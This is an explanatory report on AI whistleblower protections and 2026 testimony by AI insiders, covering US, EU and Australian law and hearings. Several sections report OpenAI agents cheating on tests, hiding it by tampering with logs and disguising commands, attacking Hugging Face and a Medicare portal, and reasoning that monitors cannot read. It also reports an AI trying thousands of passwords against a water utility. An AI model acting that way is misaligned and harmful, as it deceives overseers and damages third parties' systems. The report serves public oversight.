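| California SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders and legal fees | No | In force since January 2026 |
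| New York section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, including Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Not stated | In force; broadened in 2022 |
| EU directive | Nearly anyone with a work connection, past or present | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer or public authorities; the public under conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law | No | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 |
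| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Federal violations, security weaknesses, badly handled dangers | Managers, federal agencies, members and committees of Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No | Not enacted |

### A dangerous model and no broken law

Suppose a safety researcher at a California AI company concludes that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her managers have read her analysis and disagree. The company has followed its published safety plan, and as far as she knows, it has broken no law.

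| | A regulator | A legislator in private | A public hearing | The press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | No | No | No |
| Section 1833(b) | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| New York section 740, if it covers her | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Only for a breach | Unclear | Only for a breach, under conditions | Only for a breach, under conditions |
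| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes, if the company responded badly | Yes, if the company responded badly | Probably, on the same condition | No |

SB 53 protects an employee who assesses catastrophic risks for an AI company if she reports a biological weapons danger to California's attorney general. The danger qualifies because such a weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she does not have to be right. A marketing colleague with the same evidence would not have this protection.

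In Europe, leaving a serious AI danger unaddressed can itself break the law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Broader safety duties for companies reduce employees' need for a separate right to report dangers that break no law.

SB 53 lets an AI employee report a danger to a "federal authority" but does not make clear whether a member of Congress is one. Grassley's bill would settle this by naming members and committees. Section 1833(b) probably gives the employee immunity for confidentially telling a legislator, who is a kind of government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not apply if, to explain a danger that is legal, she reveals how the company trained the model.

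An employee might testify about a danger at a public hearing. New York's law expressly covers testimony to a public body investigating the danger. Grassley's bill covers reports to a committee but doesn't mention going public, so a company might argue that it protects only what she tells the committee in private. A court would probably reject this argument, since most committee hearings are public. A subpoena should protect her from paying damages for breaking her contract, but it does not by itself guarantee that she keeps her job.

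None of the American laws in the table protects her if she goes to a journalist. The EU directive does in some cases, for instance if she has already reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar provision to Grassley's bill, with an exception for classified information.

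The best argument for their proposal is that official channels can fail. OpenAI changed its exit agreements in 2024 because of press coverage, before any regulator had acted. The argument against it is that publication cannot be undone. If the researcher is wrong about the weapon, she has caused needless alarm, and if she is right, she may have told criminals which model to use. Requiring her to try a regulator first, except in an emergency, seems a reasonable compromise if the regulator must answer by a deadline.

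### Classified information

If a government test had produced the evidence and officials had classified it, the researcher could not take it to California's attorney general or to a legislator's uncleared staff. The usual route is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which covers employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies:

1. She reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog.
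2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible or fails to forward it accurately, she may contact the committees herself, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

This route lets Congress hear about a secret problem without the public or an enemy learning of it. But it covers only an "urgent concern", which means a serious problem with an intelligence activity and not a disagreement about policy. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern because the call did not involve an intelligence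 activity. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from the congressional committees until political pressure forced its release.

A warning about a company's AI model could fail for the same reason, because the danger lies in a commercial product even if the proof comes from a classified test. The protections against retaliation are also weaker than in most civilian laws. Federal law bars agencies and their contractors from punishing someone for an authorised report or taking away their clearance, a loss that can end a career in classified work. But whistleblowers have to seek relief inside the executive branch and generally cannot sue.

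Another law, section 4712 of the public contracts code, protects employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and no contract can waive the right. But the law excludes disclosures that concern an intelligence agency's activities, or that the employee discovered while working on an intelligence agency's contract. Intelligence agencies include the NSA, which decides which models the government's testing framework covers.

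AI staff can easily find that none of these systems covers their concern. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on highly classified networks (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An engineer on such a project might find that a model ignores instructions in a way that would also endanger civilian users. The people designated to receive reports under civilian AI laws may not be cleared to hear the details. Her concern may not qualify for the intelligence route because it is about the company's product, and the contractor law may exclude it if she learned of the problem while working for the NSA.

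Staff who help with the government's voluntary tests could be even worse off. If their company submits a model without a federal contract, the contractor law may not apply to them, yet officials can still classify the results. Congress could close most of this gap by naming an inspector general with cleared staff to receive concerns about AI, whether or not they involve an intelligence activity, and by giving people who report them the same right to sue as other private employees.

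### The security objection and the OpenAI recording case

Secret information is more likely to leak when more people receive it. Under Grassley's bill an employee could take a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and most of their offices are much easier to hack than an intelligence agency. A report on a model that can help make a weapon might include the instructions the model gave. An employee could also use a report as cover for taking files to a competitor or a foreign government.

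These are good reasons to limit what goes into a report and to give regulators secure ways to receive it, but weaker reasons to let a company fire someone for a careful warning. The researcher can tell an official what the model did and where the company keeps the test results without copying the results herself. The official can then demand them from the company. Disclosure laws also generally do not excuse crimes committed to get information. For example, Section 1833(b) does not authorise unlawful access to material, and the EU directive leaves people liable if obtaining the information was itself a crime.

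These protections would not cover the conduct alleged in an October 2026 criminal case, if the allegations are true. Federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he hid a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. OpenAI found the device on September 30, and a second one allegedly turned up in an unattended bag five days later. The authorities arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

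On October 14, Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that the engineer had not yet entered a plea, as far as was publicly known. The law presumes him innocent. The charge carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors argued for sealing the case because he might flee, and a court filing showed that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. The Justice Department's counterintelligence lawyers assisted, but the published material did not allege a motive or that a foreign government had directed him, and it did not show what the device had captured. OpenAI said nobody had taken its source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work).

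The allegations don't suggest that the engineer meant to warn anyone about a danger. But even an employee with the best motives could not use a disclosure law to justify secretly recording a meeting she was not part of. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, but California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. A researcher there who secretly records her manager dismissing a safety warning could be committing a crime. It would be much safer for her to make notes of the conversation soon afterwards and give them to a lawyer or the attorney general.

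## Former AI employees under oath in 2026

Most of the insiders who spoke publicly about AI companies in 2026 had already left them. They appeared at a civil trial in California, a Senate hearing in Washington and a hearing of the New York City Council. The trial revealed the most about what had happened inside a company, because lawyers could obtain its documents and make witnesses answer questions. At the two hearings, former employees gave opinions and forecasts freely but revealed few new facts.

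### The Musk v. OpenAI trial

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now runs a competitor. He sued OpenAI and its leaders, alleging that they had broken a promise to run it as a charity for the public's benefit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Lawyers in a civil case can demand a company's internal documents long before the trial. They can also question people under oath in depositions, which may last a full day and may later be shown to the jury on video. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from answering. But a court order usually lets each side mark documents and testimony as confidential, so that the other side may use them in the case but not publish them.

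This protection weakens as the trial approaches. Federal courts in California generally require compelling reasons to seal material that bears on the merits of a case, and these can include trade secrets but not embarrassment. Much about OpenAI therefore became public before the jury heard anything. In late 2025 the public could read a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. In 2023 he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying, and had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. In January 2026 the court released parts of the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He had written in it in 2017 about whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk.

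At the trial, the jury watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. Journalists had reported Murati's story in 2025, so the trial mainly added her sworn account. Helen Toner had been much more guarded about the safety board before the Senate in 2024. Tasha McCauley, a member of the board of directors that fired Altman, also testified by recording and described how the directors had lost trust in what he told them.

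Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified in person that the company had shifted its focus from research and safety to products. In 2024 it had disbanded her team, which studied how prepared the world was for AGI. Musk's side had called her, but under cross-examination she said she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company. Legislators rarely hear such concessions, because nobody at a hearing has the job of testing a friendly witness's account.

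Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about AI's dangers out of the trial. The jury had to decide what OpenAI's founders had promised and whether they had kept their word, and testimony about human extinction could have distracted or frightened jurors. Musk's expert witness was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had attended one of Schumer's forums. The judge let him explain some risks of AI, but after OpenAI objected, she limited what he could say about threats to humanity's existence.

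In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so nobody ruled on whether the former insiders were right about Altman. The lawyers had asked only what might help them win and focused on events before 2024, so the public learned little from the trial about how safely OpenAI was testing its models in 2026.

### The Senate hearing of September 30

A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, the Republican who had pressed Toner in 2024, held a hearing on AI agents that act outside human control. Its main example was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

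Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, was the only former OpenAI employee among the five witnesses. The others, whom the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists with their positions, were:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the attack
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people
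- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, which protects industrial control systems

Kokotajlo told the senators he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence in OpenAI and partly "so I could speak more freely about the industry". In his opening statement, published as Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he did not mention the exit agreement or any fact he was still forbidden to reveal. He had left more than two years before the Hugging Face attack, so he had no inside knowledge of it and relied on what investigators and others had published.

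His main complaint about secrecy was that OpenAI had given METR's investigators too little access. He said several groups of agents had gone rogue, and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but METR had been able to investigate only one incident and spent only six days at the company. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

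Hawley had made a similar complaint three weeks earlier, when he opened an investigation and asked Altman for documents by October 1. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry looked mainly at July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or establish when the company had learned of the agents' behaviour. According to Hawley, METR's investigators also could not question the model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and OpenAI had redacted important details about that model.

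The date on which OpenAI learned of the problem matters a great deal because Hawley accused the company of letting the tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. If he was right, the attack was a failure of management as well as a technical accident. Publishing the date would not help anyone build a model or break into a computer, whereas describing the model's design could help OpenAI's competitors.

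Painter could still give the subcommittee a detailed account. He said OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, of which only a minority joined the unauthorised message board. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort. METR had checked transcripts of the agents' work and, according to MeriTalk, found that in about 7 per cent of them an agent had successfully disguised commands it ran. METR considered the disguises it found small in scale.

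In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do. He urged companies and the government to publish more about models' capabilities, incidents involving agents and how well safeguards work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that several senators supported this, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many of their incidents, which would leave legislators with no idea how common they were.

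Hobbhahn also knew things through access that most researchers lack. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how soon AI systems might communicate in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had seen it reason in text that was partly not English and that people could not fully understand. This example was more useful to a legislator than a general warning about deceptive AI because it identified a company, a time and a specific problem.

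Gaudette showed that a witness can discuss an attack on infrastructure in public without helping the next attacker. He said an AI system had directed someone towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and had rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Listeners could learn this defence from his testimony, which revealed to attackers only that the method had failed.

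A lawsuit may reveal more about OpenAI's agents than the subcommittee could. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in California over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. If the court lets the case proceed, the group's lawyers can ask for internal records, as Musk's lawyers did.

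### The New York City Council hearing

Five days later, on October 5, the New York City Council questioned AI companies and their former employees under oath. Council speaker Julie Menin wanted evidence for a package of ten bills that would, among other things, reward whistleblowers and require outside checks on AI systems. All 51 members were due to sit together, which they rarely do, according to Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta*. The hearing lasted nearly ten hours.

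OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, The Business Times reported. Meta also sent someone, and Key4biz attributes its attendance to the same threat. The companies mostly sent policy staff. The exception was Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities and so was probably best able to answer questions about failed tests.

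The best-known witness was Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who was little known until early September, when he resigned in a series of social media posts and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. Within days, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon brought this about without revealing any company secrets, as far as is publicly known.

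At the hearing Coxon said AI companies "run on a startup mindset", moving fast and repairing the damage later, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Texas broadcaster KSAT. Such testimony about a company's culture could breach a non-disparagement clause, but Anthropic had promised in 2024 not to use one to stop people from raising safety concerns. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment (making models act as people intend) at Google DeepMind, joined by video. The main press accounts do not quote any of the three refusing a question because of a contract. This is weak evidence about their obligations, since a few articles cannot cover ten hours of testimony and a careful witness can avoid a forbidden subject without saying so.

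Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer was right that an exact figure would be little more than a guess. But the exchange shows that a company can respond to a question about probability by discussing its values instead of its products. If Menin had asked which safety tests OpenAI's latest model had failed, Dwyer would have had to give a fact or openly refuse to answer.

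Before the hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). The confidential option could help an employee who fears for her job or visa. But it doesn't release her from a contract, and her employer may still be able to identify her if only a few people knew the facts she reported. New York's section 740 also covers reports to elected local bodies, so it could protect some employees in the state who accept the offer.

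Private information is also hard for a council to use. If Menin confronted a company with a confidential report, she might expose the person who gave it to her. She could instead use the report only to decide what to ask, and the public would hear better questions without learning their source. This may be the most practical use of a confidential interview, because company witnesses would then have to confirm, deny or refuse to discuss a specific fact under oath.

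### SpaceX and the subpoena

Musk's company SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok chatbot, did not attend the October 5 hearing despite the council's subpoena. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company replied in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not send anyone. Menin said she would ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena.

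After the threat, SpaceX agreed to testify, and Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its director of global government affairs, appeared by video before the council's technology committee on October 16. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported beforehand that members planned to ask about privacy, safeguards and whistleblower protections.

Devin Kim, one of the first employees of SpaceX's AI division, told the committee at the New York hearings that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. People had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent, and Menin said she had seen it produce such images of her own face within seconds. SpaceX had since dismissed Kim. Castillo Madrid avoided questions about why, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. Menin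 said the company's testimony that it focused on safety was not credible.

A subpoena can therefore make a company send a witness without ensuring that she answers usefully. A company may have a legitimate reason not to discuss a dismissal in public, such as an employee's privacy or an expected lawsuit. But Kim had already spoken publicly, which weakens the privacy argument. The committee could have asked for the company's reasons in private, or asked only whether Kim had raised safety concerns before SpaceX dismissed him.

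### Forecasts and inside facts

Former employees can usually make forecasts without breaching a confidentiality agreement, as long as they don't use company secrets to support those forecasts. The table separates several witnesses' predictions and judgments from what they knew through their jobs or special access.

| Witness | Opinion or forecast | Inside fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, trial | Altman was hard to trust | What he told her about a safety review |
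| Rosie Campbell, trial | OpenAI put products ahead of its earlier priorities | OpenAI disbanded her team, which was already public |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Senate | About a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028 that AI can do the whole AI research process | Nothing new from his time at OpenAI in his opening statement |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Senate | Companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years | A model's reasoning was already partly unreadable |
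| Jacob Coxon, New York | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | A general description of how the companies work |
| Alex Turner, New York | The country is building its own adversary | None in the main press accounts |
| Devin Kim, New York | None in the main press accounts | SpaceX considered some nude images acceptable |

The forecasts are still worth hearing because Coxon had worked at a leading company until a month before he testified, and people who build AI may notice trends before outsiders can measure them. But a legislator cannot tell how much of his pessimism comes from something he saw at Anthropic rather than from public arguments. Company employees with at least as much access are often more optimistic. Legislators can't settle this disagreement by job title alone, so they need the evidence behind each view.

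Kokotajlo partly solved this problem by relying on published sources. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written that he barely looked at raw code anymore and struggled to engage deeply with a model's explanations throughout the day. This is a more useful fact about OpenAI in 2026 than anything Kokotajlo could have remembered from 2024. It also shows that employees can publish some revealing observations about their work, although discussing a model's design is much riskier for them.

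### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The early coverage did not identify the information or the organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

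Four days later, the subject came up at a council hearing in New York. Dugan, who covered the hearing for the *Journal*, described the alleged leak as information about rogue agents. When the council asked about the case, OpenAI's witness, Dwyer, said that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether the company had fired the researchers for sharing information. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliating against employees who report safety concerns.

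The *Journal*'s later and fuller account, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the suspected leak differently, as one concerning the internal designs of OpenAI's models. On September 1, the news site The Information had reported that the company's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks, the company began looking for the source.

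OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that the leak had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

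The two sides disagree about almost everything that would determine whether the dismissals were fair:

- **The reason.** OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. They said it never explained in writing what information they had mishandled, and all three denied giving confidential material to outsiders.
- **Contact with Greenblatt.** Korbak's job included working with METR on its investigation. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to The Information.
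- **Signal.** OpenAI said it had not approved the app for this purpose but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages were a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.
- **Wang's email access.** Wang said the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

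In a public post, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but gave no more specific reason for firing the researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company may have good reasons not to publish evidence from a leak investigation, since that could confirm the leaked secret. But it could show the evidence to an independent person, or at least tell the researchers in writing what they had done wrong. Without either step, outsiders can't tell whether it fired them for an ordinary breach of security or to punish dissent.

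The case is especially difficult because the trade secret and the safety concern are closely related. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of deception. OpenAI used these records to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni and others wanted companies to promise not to build models that hide this reasoning. To warn outsiders that a company was moving towards such a model, an employee might have to reveal part of its design that competitors would also like to know.

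California's SB 53 does not cover giving such information to an outside evaluator. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about the leak, because employees do not know exactly which conversations led to the dismissals.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Anthropic announced one version in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with them, except in certain categories, including the basic designs of its models (their architectures). This rule makes it much easier for an employee to know when she can speak. But it excludes the subject Balesni most wanted outsiders to examine, so a company using the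 same rule could still build a less readable model without METR learning about its design from the staff. OpenAI ran its own trial with METR and Redwood, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

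## Company executives questioned in private and in public: Sydney and Washington, 2026

An AI company's current executives know much more about it than people who have left, but they speak for the company and usually prepare with its lawyers. At a public hearing in Sydney in October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered questions about an AI agent that had broken into a government website. In December, members of the US Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, privately for nearly 12 hours and then publicly for more than three.

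### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

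In July Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI might have hacked other systems besides Hugging Face's. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of test and training runs and had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. The company therefore knew about it when it published its report on the Hugging Face attack two weeks later. It did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

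### A public hearing without Altman

Jason Kwon, who had signed one of OpenAI's exit letters before the 2024 scandal, appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on October 6. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman had declined to attend. The headline's "avoids full public glare" refers to Altman's absence, not to a closed part of the hearing.

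The hearing was public, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, and Parliament put a video of it online. The press accounts do not mention a closed portion or a request for one, though OpenAI could have asked for one privately. Parliament normally publishes an official transcript of public committee evidence, known as Hansard, and there is no sign it made an exception here.

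Kwon apologised. He said OpenAI's staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so had contacted technical staff in Australia instead of ministers. He said the company would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and had recently told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He also supported a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents.

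Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. He said it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". Because both companies answered in public, Australians could compare their standards, although they had to take Orr's word for the results of Anthropic's search. The committee used some of its time less well, as when an opposition member asked Kwon near the end for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI.

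Some of the most useful evidence emerged seven weeks later, on November 23, when the government tabled almost 100 pages of its emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age reports that officials did not notice OpenAI's email for about 36 hours and took until September 15 to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

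A short period of secrecy made sense while the agency repaired the flaw. But Kwon's testimony could not have shown how much of the delay the government caused, because he had no access to its internal messages.

### Australian rules on private evidence

The Australian Senate's 1988 rules for protecting witnesses make it fairly easy to ask for a private hearing. Joint committees of the two chambers generally follow Senate practice. Under these rules:

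- A committee must offer witnesses the chance to apply to give some or all of their evidence in private. If it refuses, it must explain why.
- Before it hears private evidence, it must tell the witness whether it intends to publish any of it. It must also warn that the committee or the Senate has the power to publish it.
- If a witness objects to a question, the committee decides in private whether to insist on an answer. If it insists, the witness answers in private unless the committee considers a public answer essential to its inquiry.

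The warning about publication would have helped the witnesses in the Oppenheimer hearing, who did not expect their testimony to be published. The rule on objections favors companies more than American practice does, because a congressional committee can close a hearing only on one of a few specific grounds.

The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it a crime to disclose evidence given in private without permission, with a penalty of up to six months in prison for an individual. It also makes it a crime to punish someone for testifying, including by dismissing them from their job. The Act bars Australian courts from using committee evidence to establish someone's liability, whether given in public or in private. A former employee who broke a non-disclosure agreement by testifying in Sydney would therefore have much better protection than one who volunteered the same facts in Washington.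 But the Act does not bind American courts, where a company based in California might still sue the Sydney witness.

Parliamentary privilege also prevents a person suing OpenAI in Australia from using Kwon's apology to the committee as an admission. It does not cover the apology he made to reporters outside.

Kwon therefore did not need a private hearing for this legal protection, though he might have had good reason to ask for one if the committee had wanted to know exactly how the agent got in. The committee had no practical way to make Altman travel from the United States.

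### The House interview with Jensen Huang

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, smuggled some of them to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang to appear before US House intelligence panel* reports that Jensen Huang had an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, and that US officials say she had links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the links, and Reuters could not reach her for comment.

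Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about this and other relationships. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him. Huang says that he did not believe she was a spy, that US officials never warned him about her, and that Nvidia did not sell restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them to China.

| Date in 2026 | Committee | Form | Public record |
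|---|---|---|---|
| December 1 | House Foreign Affairs Committee and House select committee on China | Private interview under oath | Redacted transcript, released on December 4 |
| December 3 | Senate Banking Committee | Public hearing under oath | Live video |
| December 10 (scheduled) | House Intelligence Committee | Classified hearing | Probably none |

The December 1 session was a "transcribed interview", which is less formal than a closed committee session. Because an interview is not a hearing, the committee does not have to vote to exclude the public, and most of its members do not take part. Only the two chairmen and the two senior Democrats questioned Huang. A lawyer from each side's staff and Huang's staff and lawyers also attended, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

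It is unclear who proposed meeting in private. That evening, the members said they planned to release a transcript, so they did not intend to keep his answers secret for long.

The main advantage of the interview was that the questioners had time to follow up. They asked Nvidia's Huang whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices, and he said, "I do not believe so." Later they asked whether he had ever fallen asleep with her and the devices in the room, and he said he believed this had happened in Shanghai in 2024, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026).

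A senator at the public hearing might not have had time for the second question. "I've only got five minutes. I could use five hours," the Republican John Kennedy said in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. But a committee could also give a few members several hours each in public. The follow-up questions were possible because the private session was long and had few questioners, and probably not because it was secret.

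### What members reported and what the transcript contained

That night, members began telling reporters what Huang had said. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had given Huang written guidance on testifying, including a reminder to be "thoughtful". The committee's Republican majority published its own summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), which stated as fact that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his devices at least once.

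Three days later the two Republican chairmen released the transcript. In the accompanying highlights, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they wrote only that she "could have had access". This is closer to Huang's testimony, since he also said he had no reason to believe anyone had taken anything. Until the release, the public could not check the earlier, stronger claim against the transcript.

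The chairmen also counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The transcript runs to 253 pages, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026), so Huang gave one of these answers about once a page. A chief executive may well not remember how many chips his company sold to one customer, but it is harder to understand how he could not recall whether he held an active security clearance. With the transcript, readers can now judge each answer in context, which they could not do from the chairmen's totals.

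The chairmen called the transcript complete, but the file's title includes the word "Redacted", and their announcement does not explain what they removed or why.

The public also can't yet make the most important comparison, between Huang's account and that of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, because the December 4 release did not include Teter's transcript. Teter gave the same committees a private interview on December 2, and members said he had contradicted Huang. Meeks told reporters Teter had said that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned this the day before, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

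### What the public hearing added

Senator Elizabeth Warren opened her statement by thanking the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, for holding the hearing "here in public", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang's prepared remarks were much like those he had given the House members, but his answers went further on a few points.

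The clearest example concerned smuggling. After the private interview, Meeks said that Huang acknowledged some American chips had reached China but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. In public, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also report him saying that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

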